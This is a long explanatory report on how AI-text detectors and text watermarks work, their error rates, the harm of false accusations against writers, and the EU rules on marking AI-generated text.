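| A chatbot rewrote her closing paragraph | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A single score would treat these articles alike, while the word-by-word estimates would point the editor to the closing paragraph. Given a random word that a model changed and a random word that it left alone, MixDetect scores the changed word higher 88.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to show an editor where to look, but far too weak to tell a writer that she did not choose a particular word. Its estimates of an edit's size are weaker still, with a correlation of only 0.38 for substituted words. Like the phrase-matching measure, MixDetect also ignores deletions.

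One of its tests used 86 argumentative essays, each with an original draft, a version revised by a person and a version revised by a model. The two human versions both averaged 0.011, while the AI versions averaged 0.594 and scored highest in all 86 sets. Jonathan Alpert's explanation of his *New York Times* essay relied partly on several rounds of editing at the newspaper, but in this small test, human editing alone did not make a text look like AI. However, MixDetect is not the detector that readers used on his essay, and Alpert also said he had accepted some automatic corrections.

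MixDetect is less consistent on AI drafts that people revised. Its developers tested two versions, one of them also trained on fully AI-generated text. On Beemo, the overall score fell after human editing in 67% and 70% of cases for the two versions, well below the 88.9% that Thai and colleagues report for EditLens on part of the same collection. On paragraphs that professional writers had revised, it fell in 97% and 78% of cases. Heavier revision lowered the score more, but even words the writers had left alone scored lower afterwards, probably because the model scores each word together with its neighbours. A person who revises one paragraph thoroughly can therefore make the untouched sentences around it look more human.

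On the main EditLens test, MixDetect reached a macro-F1 of 91.6, and its overall scores ranked texts in nearly the same order as EditLens's. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both models were trained on the same texts. If those texts misrepresent how people use chatbots, both models would have the same flaw.

### "Lightly edited" as a product label

Companies have begun to sell software that estimates how much AI has edited a text. Pangram now labels texts as fully human, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited or fully AI. In an example from its announcement, ChatGPT cleaned up a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro for submission to a literary journal, and Pangram scored the result 0.52, or lightly edited. A more "vibrant" version scored 0.79, or moderately edited. When ChatGPT rewrote the paragraph in Ishiguro's style, Pangram scored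 it 0.89 and labeled it "Fully AI", even though a person had written the original and supplied its ideas.

Pangram checked its false positive rate on reviews of scientific papers from 2022. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI. These are the company's own figures for a single genre, but they are far lower than the error rate of the best PAN system, which called a third of human texts polished. Pangram sets out to avoid false positives and has far more training data than the competition allowed.

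When Pangram published its scores for all the reviews submitted to a 2026 AI conference, some reviewers compared the scores with how they had written their reviews. One who had used a model to smooth the English said that every review was rated fully human. Another, who had written in Chinese and had a chatbot translate the reviews, got a mixture of lightly, moderately and heavily edited ratings. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the software can miss polishing and can label translation as editing. A resident who used a chatbot to translate her article from Polish might well get a similar result.

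GPTZero uses the label "AI Polished" for text that a person wrote and a model improved. Napier's *Behind the Scenes*, a post on the company's website, reports that GPTZero labelled 65% of polished documents as mixed, 24% as AI and 11% as human. In the same test, Copyleaks labelled 79% of the documents as AI, and Originality.ai labelled 93% as AI. GPTZero's label therefore spares many writers a misleading verdict, but about one in four people who polished their own drafts would still appear not to have written them.

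Even the 65% probably overstates how well the detector works on real submissions. To build its new examples, GPTZero had models polish or rewrite human texts, then discarded versions that had changed too little or too much. It rejected one version as too close to the original to count as edited, because the model had only replaced "led to" with "contributed to", changed "relied" to "rely", and made a few similar edits. Real writers submit texts with every degree of AI editing, including the borderline cases GPTZero left out.

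Both companies designed their detectors to treat the smallest AI edits as human, but an editor might want to count those edits as AI use. If a newspaper requires writers to report any use of AI, including proofreading, a "human" label from either product therefore does not show that a writer complied.

### What a detector would probably report for the six versions

The predictions below are for a good commercial detector that can label text as edited, such as Pangram's, run on the resident's 300-word article about the pool.

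| Version | Most likely result | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, unaided | Human | Strong evidence |
| B, AI supplied the arguments | Human | Inference |
| C, AI corrected the grammar | Human, occasionally lightly edited | Some evidence, mostly from other genres |
| D, AI polished the prose | Lightly or moderately edited, with many errors | Good evidence, mostly from other genres |
| E, AI drafted from notes | AI, or heavily edited | Mostly inference |
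| F, AI wrote everything | AI | Strong evidence |

The predictions for versions A and F rest on the tests described earlier, in which the best detectors made very few mistakes on unaided and fully AI-generated text. The prediction for version F does not cover articles in which the resident asked for an unusual style or disguised the result. Version B should look like version A, because her arguments for the pool are probably too common to reveal the chatbot's help.

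The training cut-offs and the low scores for Grammarly's "Fix any mistakes" suggest that a detector would label version C human. Saha and Feizi's results suggest that an older detector, or one with a badly chosen cut-off, would label it differently. The label also depends on whether the chatbot did what she asked, because if it rewrote her sentences while fixing the commas, it produced version D.

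Version D should be labeled edited more often than it gets any other label, perhaps about two-thirds of the time if GPTZero's figure is a fair guide. The rest of the time, it would be labeled "AI" if the chatbot rewrote heavily and "human" if it changed little. EditLens's training data did not include opinion articles, so the true rate could be lower.

The result for version E depends most on how much the resident revised the chatbot's draft. If she sent it unchanged, it would contain very little of her own wording, and the detector should call it AI. Most writers may do this, as they did in the British study of political paragraphs. If she revised the draft carefully, her score would probably fall into the range for version D. The detector would then give the same label to a resident who wrote her own article and had it polished as to one who polished an article written by a chatbot.

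## When a finding is reliable enough to act on

On 9 August 2026 the *Washington Post* published a guest column on AI cheating at universities by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. Semafor checked the column with Pangram, which scored it 100% AI. Schnell said he wrote it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the *Post*'s editors revised it several times. The *Post* asks guests to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Pangram's result was correct if an editor wanted to know whether AI had been used at all, but Schnell's account suggests it was wrong about whether AI had written the column.

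A detector is reliable only for a particular use. Whether an editor should act on a flag depends on the detector's error rates for the kind of AI help in question, how common that help is, and what happens to the writer if the flag is wrong.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a newspaper runs a detector on 1,000 opinion articles, and 100 of them had AI help. The base rate is the share with AI help, here 10%.

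| Situation | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the 100 articles | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| AI lightly edited them | 30% | 1% | 30 | 9 | 23% |
| AI lightly edited them, and the detector has a careless cut-off | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 60% |

Lighter editing more than doubles the share of flags that are wrong, even though the number of wrong flags stays the same. The detector still wrongly flags nine of the 900 unaided articles, but it correctly flags fewer of the aided ones. With a false positive rate of 5%, most of the writers it flags had no help. By contrast, Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.1% of opinion articles from before ChatGPT. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of aided articles would produce about one wrong flag for every 90 right ones.

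The share of essays that are AI-generated, or the base rate, matters as much as the detector's accuracy. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are right.

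The odds that a flagged text had AI help equal the odds before it was checked, multiplied by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by 90. If one guest article in six has AI help, the odds are 1 to 5 before a flag and 18 to 1 after it, so a flag is right about 95% of the time. Among veteran columnists, Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in fewer than 0.5% of articles. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same flag would be right only about 31% of the time. An editor who takes these base rates into account will trust a columnist's denial more than a guest's because of the group each belongs to. This is statistically sound, but the guest may still find it unfair.

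The percentage a detector displays usually isn't the probability that the writer used AI. Schnell notes that "98% AI" might instead mean, for example, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a percentage. A true probability would need a base rate, which the software cannot determine for a particular classroom or newspaper. In September 2025, a teacher in Maryland accused a 17-year-old of using AI and attached a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability, according to NPR (2025). The student says the work is hers. Even if 30.76% were the true probability that she used AI, she would more likely be innocent than guilty.

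### What a wrong flag costs

If an editor thinks that wrongly accusing one author is 99 times as bad as letting one AI-assisted article go unchallenged, the editor should accuse only when the odds of being right are better than 99 to 1. If 10% of articles are AI-assisted, this requires a detector that flags AI-assisted articles more than 891 times as often as unaided ones (99 × 9). A detector that flags 90% of AI-assisted articles and 0.1% of unaided ones barely qualifies, with a ratio of 900. If it flags 1% of unaided articles instead, the ratio drops to 90. If the editor only wants to ask the author for earlier drafts, the two errors might seem equally bad, and a ratio of nine would be enough. The detector that flags 30% of AI-assisted articles and 5% of unaided ones has a ratio of six, which is still too low.

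The 99 figure is a value judgment, and people who have faced a false accusation might set it higher. In November 2024, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in a history essay he had written with a tutor's help. The detector Turnitin scored it 100% AI. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents had tried two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%, but the university did not consider those results. A second offence could have led to expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. The student sued, and in January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

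Marber held that the accusation had no valid basis, partly because a later email from the professor had undermined it. The university had also broken its own rules, for example by letting the official who decided the case rule on the appeal. The ruling is narrower than a finding that the student did not use AI, which is how CBS News reported it, and Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate. According to the professor's report, the student said he had used the writing assistant Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay, so the dispute may have been partly about what counts as AI.

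Schnell describes the steps in an accusation of prohibited AI use: the text resembles AI writing, so a model probably produced it, so this person used a model, so this person broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help only with the early ones.

Small error rates also add up when people use a detector repeatedly. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which assumes Pangram's claimed rate of one false positive in 10,000. Students hand in perhaps 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing over four years of university. If instructors checked all of them, 5 to 10% of students would face a false accusation at some point. At a rate of 0.1%, a weekly columnist would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag within two years. Both calculations assume that errors are random. If errors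 fall mainly on people whose style resembles a chatbot's, fewer writers would be accused, but they would be accused repeatedly, and each new flag would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

Screening submissions does less harm if a flag leads to a conversation. Schnell points out that an author can be questioned and a finished text can't. An editor with doubts about the swimming pool article could phone the resident and ask how she would answer the council's argument about costs. Her answers would show whether she understands and holds the view she signed, which is close to what Paul Gigot says matters to the *Wall Street Journal*. They would not show who chose the words, because someone who had studied a chatbot's article could answer just as well. Silent rejection does more harm because the writer may never learn that there was anything to dispute. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged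 as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged them and who don't know why.

A detector that is too weak to justify contacting an individual writer may still be good enough for measuring a trend, because the researcher isn't accusing anyone and can correct for known error rates afterwards.

### The argument that reliable detection is impossible

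Better software would reduce these errors, but perhaps only up to a point. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that even the best possible detector will become less accurate as language models improve.

One measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly has an AUROC of 1.

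The other is the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how differently people and a model write. It is the largest possible difference, over all sets of texts, between the share of AI writing that falls in a set and the share of human writing that does. If the set with the largest difference contains 70% of AI texts and 20% of human ones, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if no text could come from both.

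The argument runs as follows:

1. At any cut-off, a detector flags some set of texts.
2. No set is more common in AI writing than in human writing by more than TV, so the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV.
3. Over all cut-offs together, this limits the AUROC to at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
4. Better models write more like people, so TV shrinks as models improve.
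5. Even the best possible detector will therefore come closer and closer to guessing.

The formula comes from a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it, the AUROC, is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595, little better than a coin toss. At a TV of 0.5, it is at most 0.875, but an editor who accepts false flags on 1% of human articles would still catch at most 51% of AI ones. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

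The mathematics is sound, but the claim that total variation distance (TV) shrinks as models improve is weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues call it an assumption and support it with two small experiments. In one, they trained simple networks of increasing size on invented three-token texts, and the larger networks came closer to the original. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the web text it was trained on. They sorted all tokens into five groups to make the calculation feasible, and the distance fell as the model grew. But GPT-2 was trained only to continue text in the manner of its training data. Companies train today's chatbots further to give helpful and agreeable answers, which can pull their style away from ordinary human writing even as the models become more capable.

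### More text as a reply

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but point out that it describes a single observation. If a detector can examine several independent texts from the same source, the TV between human and AI batches rises towards 1 as the batch grows, however small it was for one text.

Suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 per sentence. A detector flags a text if more than half of its sentences show the habit. The figures in the table are invented, with sentences treated as independent.

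| Sentences | Approximate length | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 words | 55% | 45% |
| 15 | 300 words | 65% | 35% |
| 101 | 2,000 words | 84% | 16% |
| 401 | 8,000 words | 98% | 2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV (total variation) measures the distance between AI and human writing. If models halved that distance, a detector would need four times as many samples to do equally well. In their test on real text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one.

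This reply depends on how much text there is. The sentences of one article share a topic and an author, so 15 of them provide less evidence than 15 independent ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that more are needed in that case. An editor also can't ask the resident for 8,000 more words about the pool. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several short posts by the same author before checking them. That could work for a social media account or a regular columnist if the person wrote all the posts in the same way, but not for a guest who writes once.

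### Has the gap narrowed?

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) reports that researchers have not fully agreed on whether detection can last. But since a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance (TV), its results also set a minimum TV for the texts tested. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Pangram caught 97% of the AI texts with no false flags, so TV must have been roughly 0.97 or more. On Epoch AI's less generic passages, it caught 90% with no false flags, which implies a TV of about 0.9 or more. Models have improved greatly since 2023, yet their ordinary prose remains easy to separate from human writing.

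Other studies support this. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on AI rewrites of scientific abstracts from 23 model versions. Detectors trained on the current version caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, and even a crude method based on word frequencies caught 92.9%. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that a detector trained on the right kind of text could distinguish individual AI sentences from human ones in abstracts almost perfectly. In *LLMTrace* (2025), newer models were no harder to detect than older ones, although the researchers suspect this was because their detectors were trained on more text from the newer models.

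Keeping detectors up to date is a more immediate problem. In the study of 23 versions, the more two versions differed, the worse detectors trained on one performed on the other. A newspaper using last year's detector may miss much of this year's AI text even if TV has not shrunk.

The impossibility argument does apply to edited text, and would even if models never improved. Proofread articles, like version C of the pool article, overlap almost completely with unaided ones, so TV is close to 0 and no detector can reliably separate them. For version B there may be no difference at all. People who want to avoid detection can also shrink TV. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase AI text, the share an OpenAI detector caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 100% to 60%.

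### Estimating a share without judging any one text

A researcher who wants to know how much of a large collection is AI-assisted doesn't need to know which texts are. Some flags come from AI-assisted texts and some are mistakes, so:

flagged share = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Here prevalence is the share of AI-assisted texts in the collection. Rearranged, the formula gives:

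prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 11% of a collection, and it is known to flag 60% of AI-assisted texts and 2% of other texts. The estimated share of AI-assisted texts is (11 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 15.5%. This detector misses 40% of AI-assisted texts, and about 15% of its flags are wrong, so nobody should use it to accuse an author. But both kinds of error occur at predictable rates, so the formula can correct for them. Chance variation shrinks as the collection grows. The estimate could reasonably range from 12% to 19% with 1,000 texts, and from 15% to 16% with 100,000.

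However, the researcher has to know both rates for the mix of editing in the collection, and a larger sample does not help determine them. The next table shows what the same 11% would imply under other rates.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10.2% |
| 60% | 2% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 2% | 32.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 10.9% |

A detector's true positive rate might be 90% if most AI users had a chatbot write the whole text, and 30% if most used it to polish their prose. Nobody knows the mix, so an estimate of the share of AI-assisted texts could be wrong by a factor of three. Researchers can still calculate a minimum by measuring the false positive rate on old texts and assuming a true positive rate of 100%. If a detector flags 11% of texts and its false positive rate is 2%, the minimum is (11 − 2) / (100 − 2), or about 9%. Even this could be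 too high if people have begun to pick up phrases from chatbots, as Requarth suggests, because the detector would then wrongly flag more human writing today than it did in 2022.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of AI text in a whole collection directly, by comparing how often particular words occur in human and AI writing. If "crucial" appeared in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.8% of the sentences in a collection, the same formula, with the word as the detector, would give an AI share of about 20%. The real method combines many words.

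Liang and colleagues applied it to texts from January 2022 to September 2024, including 687,241 consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These complaints are among the closest texts to letters to officials that anyone has measured at scale. Their estimated AI share was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which is the method's own error, and rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. The share in corporate press releases peaked at about 24% on one distribution service and 16% on another, and the share in press releases by United Nations country teams reached 13.7%.

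In every collection the rise slowed sharply after 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people inclined to use AI may already have been using it, or that the method may be worse at detecting text from newer models. If detection did get worse, the true positive rate was falling while the researchers treated it as fixed, and actual use may have kept rising. The early rise is much better established, because a constant error can't produce a jump from 1.5% to 15% within months of ChatGPT's release.

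### The audit of American newspapers

The study by Russell and colleagues is the largest audit of AI use in American newspapers. Besides the opinion articles described earlier, the team ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, labelling 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. It flagged 1.7% of articles from newspapers with a daily circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% from smaller ones.

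Four of the eight researchers worked for Pangram, including its chief executive, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. But the main finding holds up fairly well. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.1% of articles, as it did with the old opinion pieces, fewer than 200 of its roughly 17,000 flags are wrong. The team also checked facts and found fabricated or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 that it had labelled human. Flagged articles come more often from small newspapers with fewer editors, which may explain part of the difference, but random flags would not produce so large a gap. The share of AI-assisted articles that Pangram missed is unknown, so 9% is best read as a minimum for AI use heavy enough to leave traces.

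In the same months, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, 6.4 times the rate for their news articles (0.71%). The gap was widest at the *Post* (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.94% against 1.80%). About 86% of the flagged articles in both groups were mixed, so the gap is not simply due to guest writers submitting articles written entirely by chatbots while reporters use them only for polishing. It may still reflect differences in how heavily AI was used to edit each kind of article, because lighter editing is harder to detect.

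The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for disclosure of AI use. The author disclosed nothing in 96.5% of cases, and the publisher disclosed nothing in 94%. An earlier version of the study found five disclosures in 100 articles. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI, and two of those banned it. That leaves 12, the same as the number of publishers counted as disclosing, so a general policy may have counted as disclosure even if the article carried no notice. Some authors may also have had nothing to disclose, for instance if they had copied a passage from a press release without knowing that AI wrote it.

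Russell told the *Wall Street Journal*, "We do not accuse anyone of using AI," and said the team reports only overall trends. But the study also lists prominent opinion writers next to Pangram's labels, and its database lets anyone look up individual articles. Requarth describes how James Taranto, an editor at the *Journal*, ran three of the newspaper's opinion articles from the database through Pangram's public website and asked the writers how they worked.

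| Label in the researchers' database | Result on Pangram's website | Writer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but does not paste its text back |
| AI-generated | 44% AI, 56% human | Does not use AI |
| Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, but has stopped |

A newer version of Pangram might explain the changes, although Russell and colleagues report that the two versions they used gave consistent labels. Requarth at first concluded that detectors were suitable only for studying populations. In April 2026, after consulting independent computer scientists, he withdrew that claim and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from the major models. He still objects to naming individuals. If one of the three labels was wrong, the audit's figure of 4.56% for opinion articles would change by about 0.03 percentage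 points, but the writer would still have to explain a public label.

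## Watermarks and other records of a text's origin

The writers Taranto questioned could respond to Pangram's labels only with their own word, because nobody had recorded how they produced their articles. A watermark automatically records that text came from a chatbot, using a pattern in the chatbot's word choices that the company can detect with a secret key. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since at least 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun watermarking theirs because of a European law that took effect in August 2026. Anyone with the key can usually identify a few hundred words copied unchanged from a watermarked chatbot easily. Editing quickly weakens the watermark, though, and text without one may still be entirely AI-generated.

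### How a key replaces chance

In the earlier example, a model continued "The council should not close the" and gave "pool" a probability of 55%, "swimming" 20% and "only" 5%. To choose the next word, a program can generate a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "pool" if the number is below 0.55, "swimming" if it is between 0.55 and 0.75, and so on through the vocabulary.

Most current watermarks keep the model's probabilities and change only how the program gets the number that picks each word. The program puts a secret key and the last few words, such as "not close the", into a formula whose results look random. If the formula gives 0.62, the next word is "swimming". A reader sees an ordinary choice between two reasonable words. The company can repeat the calculation a year later, because the same key and the same three words always give 0.62. For the following word, the formula uses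 "close the swimming" and gives an unrelated number.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players can't tell the difference, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the digits in the list of moves. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes the watermark of the French AI company Mistral, gives the odds for coin tosses. Twelve tosses match a secret sequence by luck only once in 4,096 tries, so a long match is strong evidence that someone used the sequence.

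To check that 0.62 should have led to "swimming", a newspaper would need the model's probabilities at that point, which depend on what the resident typed into the chatbot. Working designs avoid this problem by giving each candidate word a score that depends only on the key and the words before it, and making high-scoring words more likely to appear. The checker then needs only the key and the finished text.

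### Counting green words

The test is easy to follow in an older design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. For each new word, the program uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then raises the probability of the green words. A person without the key will use green words about half the time. Suppose a marked model uses them 65% of the time.

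An unmarked text of 200 tokens has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. A text that the model wrote in full should average 130. The test statistic, z, is the number of standard deviations above the unmarked average, here (130 − 100) / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

If the resident wrote the text and the model changed 40 of the 200 tokens, about 26 of the changed tokens (65%) and 80 of the other 160 (half) would be green. The total of 106 gives a z of 0.85, and about one in five unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance. The last column of the table assumes that a newspaper flags texts with at least 117 green tokens, which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

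| Tokens the model chose, out of 200 | Green tokens expected | z | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 98% |
| 100 | 115 | 2.1 | 41% |
| 40 | 106 | 0.85 | 7% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1% |

Light editing by the model therefore barely raises z, and the test misses even a text that is half the model's work more often than not. Detection improves slowly with length. If the model chose a fifth of the words throughout, the text would need about 1,500 tokens, or 1,100 words, before z typically reached 2.3, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. That is nearly four times the length of the pool article.

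### Google's version

Raising the probability of green words changes how the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by choosing each word through a small tournament. Suppose the next word could only be "pool" (70% likely) or "swimming" (30%).

1. The program draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. Both may be the same word.
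2. A formula turns the key, the four preceding tokens and each candidate into a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

Each word is equally likely to score 0 or 1, which gives four equally common cases.

| Score of "pool" | Score of "swimming" | Chance that "pool" wins | Chance that the winner has a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
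| 1 | 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% | 51% |
| Average | | 70% | 60.5% |

In the third case, "pool" loses only if both candidates are "swimming", which happens 9% of the time. In the fourth, it wins only if both are "pool", which happens 49% of the time. Averaged over the four cases, "pool" still wins 70% of the time, as it would without a watermark, but the chance that the winning word has a score of 1 rises from 50% to 60.5%.

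The published version runs 30 rounds with new scores in each, and the winners of one round meet in the next. Actually running every round would require drawing over a billion candidates for each token, so the program calculates the outcome directly. To test a text, the key holder computes the 30 scores for every token and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

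If the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. A model also has almost no choice of words when it proofreads. It has much more freedom in an opinion article than in a formula or a list of facts, so opinion writing that a chatbot produces itself should be fairly easy to watermark.

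### How often the test is right

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI, which announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts and tested it on passages about psychology. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, which are about as long as the pool article. Detection rates were much lower on mathematics.

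Even modest editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's interview with Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, gives results for texts of 400 tokens. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

The fall is steep because each word's score depends partly on the words before it. If the formula uses four preceding tokens, as Google's does, replacing one word can spoil five scores. Randomly changing 10% of the words leaves about 59% of the scores intact (0.9 to the fifth power), and changing 25% leaves only about 24%. OpenAI's formula may use a different number of tokens, but the principle is the same.

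A watermark is not obviously more accurate than a good style-based detector on unedited AI text. Pangram did at least as well in the test by Desai and colleagues, though on different texts. The advantage of a watermark is that the key holder can calculate its false positive rate in advance. A person without the key matches it only by chance, however plain or polished their English is, so the test should treat native and non-native writers alike. It also doesn't depend on chatbots keeping a recognizable style.

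This advantage shrinks if an editor checks the same article against many companies' keys. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of texts would together wrongly flag nearly 10%. Each would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to bring the total back to 1%. Mistral's tests of its own watermark suggest that this is feasible for unedited text. At that rate, the watermark was detectable in 91 to 95% of 256-token responses, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain.

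### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Publishers have separate duties.

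The law makes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user put in. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) points out that the Act does not define an assistive purpose. The exception probably covers correcting the grammar of a person's own text, as in version C of the pool article. It may or may not cover version D, in which the chatbot polished every sentence.

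Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that systems launched before 2 August 2026 also have a transition period. A company's older and newer systems may therefore differ in what they mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can meet the duty. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Companies may choose whether to sign it, but the law binds them either way. For text, signatories accept these main terms:

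- They add a watermark to free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The Code exempts very short text.
- They add digitally signed metadata if the text is in a file that can hold it, such as a PDF or a Word document.
- They provide a way to test for the marks, but they may limit the test for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, until more reliable methods exist.
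- They make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service.

The pool article is long enough to meet the 200-token threshold, but a two-line comment on a petition is not. The list of experts includes regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, so a newspaper should be able to get access. A resident accused of using AI has no such right and may be unable to test her own article.

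Signed metadata records who made a file and shows whether anyone has altered the record since. It can hold more information than a watermark and doesn't depend on the wording. But the resident will probably paste her article into an email, which won't copy the metadata from the original file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the same weakness for images, where uploads and screenshots can remove the metadata.

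### Which companies mark their text

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the European Commission. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The supported models include its newest ones and many released before August. Anthropic warns that six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice. Its detector is in private preview, open to eligible regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some business customers.

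OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it said it would start watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the coming weeks. Businesses that build on its models can turn on watermarking anywhere, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and gives no information about the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

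Google's watermarks go back the furthest. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google already embeds its SynthID watermark in most of its AI-generated text. Google has also released the code for the text version, according to InfoQ (2026), so other companies can use it with their own keys.

Whether a text carries a watermark depends on the product and the place. If the resident asked ChatGPT for her article in Ireland, it would probably carry one, but in Ohio it would carry none by default. An article from Claude would carry one in both places. The US has no federal rule that requires watermarks, and California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

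### What a found or missing mark means

A watermark is evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. The table applies this to the pool article, assuming that the chatbot has a watermark like Claude's and the newspaper has access to the detector.

| How the article came about | Likely test result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, unaided | No mark | The resident chose every word |
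| B, AI supplied the arguments | No mark | The resident chose every word |
| C, AI corrected the grammar | Usually no mark | The model chose too few words |
| D, AI polished the prose | Either | Depends on how many words changed |
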